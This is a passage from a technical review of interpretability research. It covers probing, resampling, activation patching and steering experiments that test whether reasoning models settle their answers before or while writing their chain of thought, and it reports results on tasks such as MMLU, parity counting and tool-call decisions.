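Both targets were readable. At layer 22, the next-mention probe was 0.230 more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, and the final-answer probe was 0.628 more accurate. The next-mention gain minus the final-answer gain is therefore −0.398 at layer 22, and it is −0.403 at layer 31. The gap on DecisionDepth has the opposite sign. At all these positions, the next letter mentioned differs from the final answer, so the final-answer probe cannot have scored well by detecting the next letter.

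In follow-up analyses that they had not planned in advance, Han and colleagues looked for other trivial explanations:

- Before the model had referred to any option letter, the final-answer probe was already 0.402 above its baseline.
- On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. It was tracking the model's choice, not the truth.
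- Copying the most recently mentioned letter would beat the baseline by only 0.175, so the probe was doing more than repeating recent text.

The first of these is the best evidence for early commitment, but the search was only for references to letters. If a model's output had already supported an option by describing its content without giving its letter, it would still have been counted as naming no option.

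In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), copying is also a poor explanation of how written reasoning helps. The "probe" is a model that receives the reasoning in its prompt. Removing every sentence that declared the answer reduced the benefit by only about half a percentage point on a set of logic questions.

In the MMLU comparison, the next mention is harder to predict than the final answer because it keeps changing during a response, while the final answer stays the same. Even guessing the best single letter for each question would match the next mention only 58% of the time. The two raw numbers therefore don't measure how much information the activations hold about each target, so Han and colleagues also expressed each result as a share of the possible improvement over the baseline. The final answer still scored higher, at 0.868 against 0.324 for the next mention.

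This was their third attempt at such a follow-up. The first, on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, failed a check with shuffled labels. The second, on Llama-3.1-8B, failed because the model went through the options from A to D and then stated its conclusion without giving a letter, so the next letter was a poor indicator of its preference. They therefore treat the result as established only for Qwen3-8B.

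### Why the order reversed

Almost everything changed between the two experiments:

| | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Reasoning | Ordinary text | Thinking section |
| Responses kept | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |
| Positions | One token before a wrong candidate | Every position with a different letter in the next 64 tokens |
| Probe's input | One activation | All activations so far |
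| Easier to read | Next mention | Final answer |

Several of these differences could plausibly produce the reversal. A single activation just before a name is an ideal place to read that name. On MMLU the next mention may be dozens of tokens away, which should make it harder to predict. The attention probe can also gather traces of the final answer from the whole text. Boppana and colleagues turned to attention probes because they could read so little from single activations, so the type of probe may partly explain the weak final-answer result on DecisionDepth.

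Han and colleagues tried to separate the causes by testing two models on both tasks with the same attention probe. The DecisionDepth half of the comparison failed because the next-mention probes did not train properly. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 improved on their training data. The researchers did not calculate accuracies from these probes and warn against taking the failure to mean that the information was missing. The small probe had, after all, read the next mention almost perfectly in the same model on the same kind of puzzle, though with thinking switched off.

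On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B showed the same order as Qwen3-8B, with a difference of −0.356 at layer 19. Han and colleagues call this result exploratory because they changed one of their rules after an initial check failed. If the result holds, the choice of model is unlikely to fully explain the reversal, since Qwen3.5-4B would have shown both orders. The task, the positions, the probe and the use of a thinking section remain possible causes.

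An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that the task alone may not explain it either. They tested the distilled DeepSeek model on MMLU-Redux with a probe that pooled only 64 tokens, placed just before the model named an option other than its final answer. As on DecisionDepth, the probe predicted the next option more accurately (0.794) than the final answer (0.303). However, a probe trained on shuffled labels also beat chance, because models tend to discuss options in alphabetical order, and Han and colleagues do not count the result as evidence.

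### A measure that needs no trained probe

Researchers who favour early commitment can reply that their clearest measurement, the answer margin, comes from the model's own probabilities. It uses no probe trained on labelled examples, so memorisation and probe capacity are not concerns. Belinkov recommends methods without trained parameters for much the same reason. The forced answers in other studies share this advantage because the model produces them itself.

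The reply also partly answers the worry about the next word. Because the margin compares two complete verdict lines, it measures a preference between verdicts even when the model is about to write something else. This answer is weaker near the end of the parity responses, where the margin may just reflect the "even" or "odd" that the template puts on the line before the verdict.

The margin also depends on which answer phrases the researcher chooses. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on questions with two possible answers, mostly with short, fixed templates, so their findings don't validate probe results on four-option questions, where the model may reason for thousands of tokens.

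The margin also doesn't show that the preference at one moment helps produce the final answer. The model could recompute the answer from the sum when it reaches the verdict line, and the earlier margin would look the same. Han and colleagues can't settle this either, because their steering failed its own preliminary check. When Zhang and colleagues steered along the direction that best predicted the margin, the margin moved the intended way at 68% of tested positions at the highest strength. The average shift was 0.115, while the average margin before steering was about 2.6, which is probably why the generated answers stayed the same.

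## The view that the written reasoning settles the answer

A model has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. When the model writes out its reasoning, it runs a new pass for every token, and each pass can build on results already in the text. On a problem with many ste, the model may therefore not favour any answer until it has written the intermediate results. People who hold this third view accept that easy answers can form early, but argue that on harder problems, and in models trained to reason at length, the model works out the answer by writing.

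### Sums that take one step and sums that take more

An early test dates from December 2024. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B problems such as:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

Finding B takes one step and finding A takes two. The prompt included three worked examples, and the model solved nearly every problem by writing out a string of equations. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each token position and layer, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others. They counted a value as computed once a probe at any layer predicted it with more than 90% accuracy.

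Before the reasoning began, the probes read B with 99.7% accuracy and A with only 54.7%. Swapping the order of the equations made no difference, because the one-step value was still the one they could read early. A longer problem (A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2) gave the same pattern:

| Value | Steps needed | Best accuracy before the reasoning | Best accuracy during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
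| B | 2 | 49.0% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 25.1% | 100% |

The lower figures are still well above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits, but a probe can beat chance by learning to narrow the range of possible values. Every value is a single digit, so if A = 7 + B, then A must be 7, 8 or 9. Accuracy above 10% therefore need not mean that the model had partly solved the problem.

The model also did some early work that was irrelevant to the answer. When a problem included an equation that the question did not depend on, the probes identified the equation's result with 99.1% accuracy before the reasoning, but with at most 34.5% accuracy during it. The model apparently solves whatever it can in one step while it reads the prompt, whether or not the answer depends on the result.

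Eight other models behaved much the same way. In the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, even the one-step value was 86.5% before the reasoning, just below the threshold.

### How far ahead the answer is readable

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, extended the question to 12 tasks, from general knowledge to logic puzzles. They studied the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The trained model wrote about 1,000 characters of reasoning per problem, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3-32B. Because the trained model's reasoning was so direct, they expected it to show the most planning these tasks allow.

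Their probe compresses one activation h to 256 numbers, expands it again and passes it to the model's own output layer:

P(answer) = softmax(GELU(hA)B · L)

The probe learns the matrices A and B, while L is the model's fixed output matrix. GELU is a standard non-linear function, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. All the tasks have short answers that fit within 20 tokens.

The clearest result comes from Parity, a task in which the model counts how often a given digit occurs in a sequence and says whether the count is even or odd. The table gives the probability the probe assigned to the final answer, where 0.5 is chance.

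| Point in the written count | Task-trained Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits left | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| One digit left | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| No digits left | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest value after that | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Although the prompt contains the whole sequence, the probe still did not detect the answer when one digit was left to count. In another task, where the model has to say whether two points in a network are connected, the answer became readable only after the reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

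A score at chance can also mean that the probe is too weak, as Han and colleagues showed. That is unlikely here, because the same probe identifies the answer almost perfectly one step later, and because the models did little better than guessing when they had to answer these two tasks without reasoning.

On general-knowledge and common-sense questions, by contrast, the probe's accuracy rose near the beginning of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan. On almost all the tasks, the early probe was less accurate than the model answering with thinking switched off, and the model was more accurate still when it reasoned first. The comparison puts the probe at somewhat of a disadvantage, since it uses one activation while a direct answer draws on the whole prompt.

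The early signal could show when reasoning was unnecessary. If the probe was confident within the first five tokens, the researchers stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly. With their stricter setting, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions, 1.2% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA and none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points, but it could not have fallen much, because the model skipped its reasoning on an average of just 2.8% of questions across all 12 tasks.

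Xu and colleagues also looked for signs that the models plan their reasoning in advance, and found few. Probes on the trained model could usually rank the correct token among their top five predictions only for the next two tokens. The probes could predict the length of the reasoning on Parity and one other task, but on those tasks it follows from the length of the input.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. Accuracy was above 90% before the first reasoning token in all four combinations of model and test set, dropped during the reasoning, and returned to nearly 100% at the end. Someone who had probed only the middle of the reasoning might have concluded that the decision was still open. On Parity, by contrast, probe accuracy was near chance from the start.

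### Resampling from each point in a response

Resampling can show whether the answer could still have changed, which a probe can't. The researcher keeps a response up to some token, has the model write the rest many times with random draws, and counts the final answers. If nearly all of them agree, the answer is already settled at that token. Unlike forced answering, resampling lets the model finish its response, including any check that might change its answer.

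Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, applied a detailed version of this to Llama 3.2 3B. At each token position in a response, they took three steps:

1. Keep the text before that position and list the most probable tokens the model could write next.
2. Try each of these tokens in turn, sample several completions, and extract the final answer from each.
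3. Average the answers, weighting each token by its probability.

The result is an outcome distribution, which gives the probability of each final answer from that point. Suppose that the next word is "profit" with probability 0.6 or "loss" with probability 0.4, and that answer B follows in 90% of completions after "profit" and 5% after "loss". (These numbers are invented.) The probability of B is then

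0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56

Once the model has written "loss", the probability of B drops to 0.05.

Something very similar happened in their main example. The model was told that a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and it had to work out the profit or loss if the book sells for 25.75. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is B, a 3% profit. The model found the cost correctly but then began to "calculate the loss". At the word "loss", token 114, the outcome distribution swung from B towards D, a 3% loss, and the model went on to answer D.

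This is good evidence that the text can settle an answer. If the model had already been bound to write "loss", resampling from just before that word would nearly always have produced it again, and the distribution would have barely moved. It moved sharply, so choosing a different word there would often have led to a different answer.

Zur and colleagues then tested whether steering could still make the model answer B. They built a steering vector from 500 responses that ended in B and 500 that ended in other answers, and added it at every token from a chosen starting point onwards. For each starting point, they sampled ten continuations and measured how much more often B came up than without steering. Steering was fairly successful until token 114, then its success fell almost to zero.

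Starting later leaves fewer tokens to steer, but that should produce a gradual decline rather than a sudden drop. A mismatch between the vector and the steered positions is also a poor explanation, because the vector came from near the end of the responses and should have suited late positions better than early ones.

Across the positions in this example, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability of B without steering, and the average correlation over four examples was 0.64. Steering towards an answer worked best where the model still had a fair chance of reaching that answer without steering. Four examples from one small model are weak evidence. The researchers also chose questions on which the model gave its most common answer only four to six times in ten. A question that the model answers the same way every time may have no such turning point.

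They also tested how much of the outcome can be predicted from the words alone. They trained one linear probe to predict the outcome distribution from Llama's activations and another to predict it from the activations of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, reading the same text. On ten questions, the prediction error was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always assigning all the probability to the most common answer. Most of the information was therefore in the text itself. Llama's activations may hold some extra information, but Gemma is also the smaller model, which could explain part of the gap.

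### Steering only the thinking section

If the reasoning produces the answer, steering only the thinking section should have nearly the same effect as steering the whole response. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Sparks of Rationality*, a study of emotion and economic choice. They gave Qwen3-4B choices between a guaranteed sum and a gamble, along with related tasks. With thinking on and no steering, the model nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. For example, it would choose a 55% chance of $40, worth $22 on average, over a guaranteed $20. Steering with a fear vector made it more cautious.

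In the main experiments, the researchers added the vector to every generated token. In a follow-up, they added it only during the thinking section, at a fairly high strength of 40, and not during the final reply. They compared the two methods on the model's willingness to gamble, how it weighted probabilities and sums of money, and whether it accepted bets that could lose money. Some details changed, but limiting the steering to the thinking section did not reliably weaken the effect.

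Tak and colleagues conclude that much of the influence passes through the reasoning. The model computed the later tokens of its reply without steering, so the effect must have reached them through the earlier text or through the altered keys and values in the cache. Neither this experiment nor Zhu and Zhu's separates the two routes.

The comparison is also limited because the reply is only a few words long. The two versions therefore steer almost the same tokens and would probably give similar results in any case. Steering only the reply would have been more informative, but the researchers do not report doing so.

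They do report that with thinking switched off, the effect of anger on judgements of blame shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. This fits the idea that emotional steering works by changing the reasoning, but timing could also explain it. Without a thinking section, steering that covers only generated tokens may start too late to affect the answer.

In a different setting, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that steering one reasoning model had much less effect when they held its written reasoning fixed than when they let the model rewrite it.

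### Carrying an answer and producing it

An answer can depend on the written reasoning even if the reasoning did not produce it. Suppose a model favours "yes" once it has processed the prompt, writes an argument for "yes", and then takes its answer from that argument. Replacing the argument with one for "no" would change the answer, even though the original argument only passed on a preference the model already had.

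Kudo and colleagues demonstrated exactly this for the one-step values that their probes could read early. In the problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, the answer is 7. They patched in activations from a run where the second equation was B = 2 + 3, which makes the answer 6. They did this for 2,000 problems under three conditions:

| Where they patched the prompt | Reasoning | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
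| Where B was readable | Written by the model after the patch | 100% |
| At later tokens, where B was hard to read | Written by the model after the patch | 0% |
| Where B was readable | Original reasoning, forced | 0% |

The patched value always carried through to the answer when the model wrote its own reasoning, but the same patch had no effect when the researchers forced the original reasoning. The early value of B was therefore a cause of the answer, but it acted only through the written reasoning. If the researchers had run only the forced condition, they might have concluded that the early activations did not matter.

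The forced text makes the last step very easy. It contains "1 + 6" just before the answer, so the model only has to add two visible digits. Early activations might have some direct influence on the answer when the reasoning leaves more to infer. Kudo and colleagues ran the patching on only one model and one type of problem.

Changing the text or holding it fixed can't by itself show where an answer came from. To show that the reasoning produced it, a researcher also needs evidence that the model did not favour the answer beforehand. The parity task provides this evidence, because the probe stayed at chance until the count was complete and the models could not solve the task without reasoning. The book problem also provides it, because the outcome was still open just before the word "loss". For the forecasters that Sarfati and colleagues studied, the answer forced before any reasoning mostly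 matched the final one, which suggests that the reasoning carried an answer the model already favoured.

A written step may also play no part in the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls such steps decorative. The researchers put an error into a step and checked whether the model still reached the correct answer. If it did, adding a vector to that step's activations could make the model follow the error and answer wrongly. Subtracting the vector could make the model disregard an error that had misled it. The answer changed without any change to the words, so the text alone did not determine it.

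A similar result concerns confidence. When a reasoning model proposes an answer partway through its reasoning, it may accept the proposal or go back and reconsider. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that steering the activation at the proposal's last token influenced this choice more reliably than rewriting the proposal to sound more or less certain. The experiment measured whether the model reconsidered, not whether its final answer changed, but it shows that more than the wording affects what the model does next.

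### Which view fits which tasks and models

| View | Tasks where it fits best | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is settled before it is written | Choosing a tool, recall and common-sense questions, forecasting from supplied articles, comparing two sums | Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B, DeepSeek-R1, trained forecasters |
| A readable answer is not yet a decision | Puzzles in which the model names candidates one after another | Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.1-8B |
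| The written reasoning settles the answer | Counting, tracing a path, arithmetic with several dependent steps | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-32B |

The candidate puzzles probably also fit the written-reasoning view, since Llama-3.1-8B could not solve them without reasoning. Han and colleagues' warning applies to any probe that might be detecting the next word.

Results on competition mathematics fall between the early view and the written-reasoning view. In the traces that Scalena and colleagues kept, the model needed to reason, but it often settled its answer long before it finished reasoning.

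How early an answer becomes readable seems to depend more on the task than on whether developers trained the model to reason. Qwen3-32B is a reasoning model, and it showed early signs of the answer on general-knowledge questions but none on Parity. Boppana and colleagues found a similar contrast between easy and hard questions in DeepSeek-R1. Training on the tasks themselves didn't make the Parity answer readable earlier either. The trained Qwen2.5-7B wrote far less than Qwen3-32B, but its answer also became readable only after the last digit.

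Larger models may work out somewhat more before they start writing. In Kudo and colleagues' two-step problem, the probes read A before the reasoning with 54.7% accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 72.5% in the 14-billion version and 69.7% in the 32-billion. Accuracy did not reach the 90% threshold in any of the three until the model had begun to write out the steps.

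## Whether the early internal state causes the answer

Suppose a probe reads a model's activations at the end of the prompt and predicts "yes", and the model writes "yes" three hundred tokens later. If the answer was settled early, those activations should help to produce it. They might instead be a by-product that has no effect on later computation, as sceptics about probes suspect, or they might matter only by shaping the written reasoning. To test this, researchers steer along the direction the probe found and count how many answers change. Several groups did this in 2026, and most changed many answers. Those changes support different conclusions depending on which tokens the researchers steered.

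### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso combined probes, edited reasoning and steering in one set of experiments. They used five models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each model answered four sets of two-choice questions:

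- Anachronisms asks whether a sentence contains something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima.
- Social Chemistry asks whether an action is socially acceptable.
- Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible.
- Logical Deduction asks whether a conclusion follows from premises about, for instance, the order of three books on a shelf.

The prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activation at the final colon, the last token before the model's own reasoning. From 500 training questions, they computed a vector w by subtracting the average activation before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers.

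They predicted the answer to a new question from how closely its activation pointed along w. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" response scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" response, so 0.5 is chance. They also shuffled which option was (A) and which was (B), so w could not simply encode a preference for a letter.

The table gives the range over the five models for each task, along with results from removing or replacing the reasoning.

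| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers that changed without the reasoning | Answers that changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to 11.8 | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to 2.6 | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808 to 0.961 | 7.4 to 11.2 | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
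| Logical Deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to 24.2 | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The probes tracked the model's own judgement and not just the truth. Gemma 2 2B got only 77% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.997. A probe that only detected real anachronisms could not have done so well, because 23% of the model's answers were wrong.

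The researchers attribute the weaker results on Logical Deduction to the models working out those answers as they write, but the results for individual models fit this explanation poorly. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on that task, from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet it had the highest AUC. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC. A low AUC need not mean that the reasoning produced the answer, because the answers of a weak model that partly guesses would be hard to predict at any point, particularly as the researchers sampled its responses at random.

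### Removing the reasoning and replacing it

For each combination of model and task, the researchers took 50 responses with correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis followed by "So the best answer is:". In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on Sports Understanding, where 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers changed.

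They regard this as the direct test of whether the answer forms before the reasoning, but it supports the slightly weaker claim that the model can reach the answer without the reasoning. The model still processes the ellipsis and the answer phrase, and could work out the answer there. This may be what happens on Logical Deduction, where the probes at the colon did poorly but few answers changed. Using only correct responses also favours questions that are easy for the model.

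In the other test, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On Anachronisms, these edits changed more than half of every model's answers, even though this was one of the two tasks where the probes were almost perfect and removing the reasoning made little difference. A model can therefore have an answer available early and still give the opposite one when the reasoning points to it.

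### Steering towards the wrong answer

The researchers then tried to change the answers by adding w to the activations in the layer where the probe had worked best, at every generated token. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer, raising the strength α from 0 to 20 in steps of 2.

To check whether steering with any vector would disrupt the model, they also steered with a random vector instead of w, drawing a new one for each of 50 questions. Each random vector was perpendicular to w and had the same length.

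They plot the flip rates as curves without listing the values. Steering with w changed more answers than steering with the perpendicular vectors for every model and task. The perpendicular vectors also changed many answers, and their flip rate tended to level off near 50%, as expected if the model no longer responds to the question and picks between two options at random. The evidence that w affects the answer is therefore the gap between the two curves, since random picking alone could produce a 50% flip rate under strong steering.

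The gap was widest for the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This was mainly because the perpendicular vectors affected them less, since w itself was about as effective in the smaller models. Strong steering produced many responses with no readable answer, so most sweeps stopped before α reached 20.

### The reasoning that comes with a flipped answer

When steering changed the answer, the written reasoning often changed with it. In one example, a model had to judge whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it stated a true premise and correctly answered no. With the "yes" vector at a strength of 8, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. The second answer follows logically from an invented premise, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation.

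In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them. For example, Gemma 2 2B had to say whether limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, and the question stated that they were. Under steering, the model repeated that limes were the cheapest but then answered that the statement was implausible.

The researchers use these two patterns to answer two objections. They argue that if steering merely damaged the model's reasoning, the model would be unlikely to produce exactly the false premise that supports the new answer. If steering worked only by changing the written reasoning, the answer should not change when that reasoning stays correct.

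Many flips fit neither pattern. GPT-5-mini sorted the steered responses, then sorted a random sample of 200 again as a consistency check, and its labels matched 81.5% of the time. On the first pass, it labelled 47 of the 200 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. In another 108, it found both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them. It labelled the last 5 as sound, which must be a mistake because all the answers were wrong. Responses with both faults became relatively more common as the steering strength increased, so general disruption probably accounts for many of the flips.

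### Why the flips do not show that an early state changed

Cox and colleagues steered every generated token, including those that produce the final answer, which offers a simple alternative explanation for the cases with correct reasoning and a wrong answer. In the limes example, the vector could have had no effect on the reasoning and changed only the choice at the end. The researchers acknowledge this. Separating the two explanations would require stopping the steering before the answer phrase, which they leave to future work. They conclude that w exists before the reasoning and can influence the answer, but they take no position on whether steering along it changes an early commitment.

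The steering window also leaves out the early state. The probe read the activation at the colon, but steering began at the next token, so the activation at the colon, its cache entries and the first generated token didn't change. The experiment took a direction from the early state and applied it to later ones, so it can't show what the model would have answered if the activation at the colon had been different.

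The method hardly worked on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Its answers were much harder to predict from the colon on every task except Anachronisms, where the AUC exceeded 0.9. Steering changed few answers on any task, including Anachronisms, and had about as little effect as the perpendicular vectors. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write, but they also say that their steering method may not suit such models.

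### Steering a decision to use a tool

Two other reasoning models did respond to steering. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, a decision that probes could predict before the first reasoning token. They built their steering vector from activations at that point, the same way Cox and colleagues built w, but with tool calls in place of "yes".

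They added the vector during both prompt processing and decoding, so steering covered the prompt, the whole thinking section and the decision. They don't specify which prompt tokens received the vector. The table shows how many decisions changed at the highest strength with thinking on, using 100 examples for each figure. When2Call and BFCL are public sets of requests that come with descriptions of the available tools.

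| Model and test set | From a tool call to none | From none to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues summarise the range as 7 to 79% of decisions changed, although a few settings at the lowest strength changed only 2 or 3%. As a control, they steered with a direction that separates true from false statements in a set of logic puzzles, which changed no decisions. This control is more demanding than a random vector, because the model presumably uses that direction for something. However, they describe adding it "during generation", so they may have applied it to fewer tokens than the tool vector.

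With thinking off, steering at the same strength changed 18 to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions, compared with 26 to 62% with thinking on. The steering vector may therefore work partly by changing what the model writes before it decides. But the vector also acted on many more tokens when the model was thinking, which could explain the difference too.

The reasoning again tended to justify the new decision. One user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music when it was not steered, but with steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models classified the responses, and they agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had made up facts, settings or intentions on the user's part.

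Steering a model away from a tool call was more likely to make its reasoning longer and more hesitant, whether or not the decision changed. In the When2Call examples where Qwen3-4B kept its tool call despite the steering, its average reasoning length grew from 208 tokens to 477.

Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict GPT-OSS 20B's tool decisions well before it began to reason, but they did not steer it. They judged that it needed a different steering technique because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Cox and colleagues' weak result may therefore reflect their method as much as how the model reasons.

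### Choosing between two documents

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave small models a question and two contradictory documents. In one example, the first document dates Ireland's independence to 1922 and the second to 1985. The main model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, usually answered from one document without mentioning the other. Assefa and Cho looked for a direction in the model's internal state that shows which document it is using, then steered the model along that direction.

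Layer 13 activations, averaged over the answer tokens, identified the chosen document with an AUC of 0.994. Probes at the end of the prompt or at the first token of the response were much weaker. By this measure, the choice of document is not clearly readable before the reply begins.

Their steering window covered the last 32 tokens of the prompt, and the tokens from four before the start of the answer to two after it. They set these positions using the unsteered response. Without steering, the model answered from the first document on 97 of 200 sampled prompts and from the second on 103. Steering towards the second document moved 41 answers to it and one away from it, while steering towards the first moved 35 answers to it and one away. Steering with random vectors left the proportions almost unchanged.

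These effects are selective, and steering the end of the prompt may have contributed to them. But Assefa and Cho also steered the start of the answer, where the direction was easiest to read, and they did not test the two parts separately.

In a different model, Gemma 3 1B, steering only the response changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 of 960 for random vectors. Of the 28 changes, 27 were in the intended direction. The rate may be much lower than in the Qwen experiment because the prompt tokens were not steered, but the model was also different and the steering was far weaker, with a strength of 0.05 compared with 2 or 3 on the same scale.

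Whether the model tells the user about the contradiction seems to be decided separately from its choice of document. In Qwen, the best signal for this came from layer 17 at the last position before the response, though it was weaker than the signal for the choice of document. Assefa and Cho steered the last prompt token and the first 12 generated tokens on 109 prompts where the model had ignored an instruction to point out any conflict. The model then acknowledged the conflict in up to 29 cases, and adding a second direction at a later layer raised this to 46. One reply can thus involve two choices that become readable at different times, and a steering window that works for one may not work for the other.

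### Moving the margin without changing the answer

Zhang and colleagues used a much narrower window in their steering pilot. At a given point in the response before the verdict, they steered only the newest token, at layer 24, along the direction that best predicted the answer margin (the log-odds of "yes" over "no"). They then recalculated the margin.

| Strength | Average shift in the intended direction | Positions where the favoured answer changed |
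|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.115 | 1.6% |

The shift grew with the strength, so steering in this direction does affect the margin. But if the trend stayed linear, reversing a typical margin of about 2.6 would take a strength of about 180, and the steering would probably disrupt the model at a much lower strength, so it is unsurprising that the generated answers stayed the same.

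The pilot edited one token, while the experiments that changed many answers edited dozens or hundreds, so the results do not contradict each other. After a single edit, the model can still attend to all the unsteered text before it and recompute the answer at later tokens. It is also possible that the direction predicts the margin but has little effect on it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they have shown local sensitivity, not control of the answer. They suggest comparing interventions before and after the commitment time, which would test more directly whether commitment makes an answer harder to change.

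### Controlling an answer and finding how the model produces it

Even if a steering vector reliably flips the answer, it may not act through the mechanism the model normally uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares an edit that acts on a value the model uses in its computation with a steering vector that apparently does not.

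For the first case, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a list of moves and write down the current state after each one. A running total illustrates the principle. Suppose a model has written 7, and a researcher changes its internal activation to represent 12 while the text still reads 7. If the model computes from that activation, "add 3" should give 15 and "add 5" should give 17. If the change only favoured the answer 15, the model would give 15 both times.

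Shih and colleagues edited one token at one layer in this way. In two versions of the task, the model's next state matched the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had changed what the model was computing from. In a second model, Mistral-7B, the edited value determined the next state in 93% and 94% of cases.

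They then examined function vectors, a common kind of steering vector, on two ordinary tasks. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples, paired with their own answers in the correct prompts and with mixed-up answers in the shuffled prompts. They computed the vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over correct prompts. Adding it to the final token of a shuffled prompt made the model favour the correct answer again.

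If the vector works by restoring the model's normal state, copying in the activation from the correct prompt should work too. The vector should also work when shrunk to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. The table shows how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the alternative. Values are scaled so that 1 is the effect of copying in the correct-prompt activations at the chosen layer and every layer above it, which produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in both models.

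| Change at the final prompt token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

Both predictions failed. The vector worked only at full strength, when it was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. It changed the answer without recreating the activation the model normally has at that point.

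Copying the natural activations at all the later layers worked every time, so the failure of the single-layer copy doesn't show that they are irrelevant. After a single-layer copy, later layers can still attend to the shuffled examples, which may undo the change. Shih and colleagues accept that the model's normal state could be spread over several tokens or formed in later layers. For each model, they chose one setting where steering worked well, so they can't say how common the mismatch is.

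In their Llama experiments, vectors of the same length as the intended one, but built from other tasks or from the prompts themselves, had little effect or the wrong effect. In Qwen, three such vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665, slightly better than the intended one, while a random vector scored only 0.175. Beating a random vector in the other experiments is therefore weak evidence that the chosen direction was special. Cox and colleagues compared w only with random perpendicular vectors, so some other meaningful direction might have changed as many answers.

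They also tested whether the vector represents the correct answer independently of the word used to express it. When they swapped the answer labels, the unsteered model followed the new labels, but the vector's effect did not reverse, and part of it stayed tied to a particular word. Cox and colleagues shuffled the option letters, which reduces this problem in their experiments, but w could still favour an option whose text begins with "Yes".

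### What a successful flip establishes

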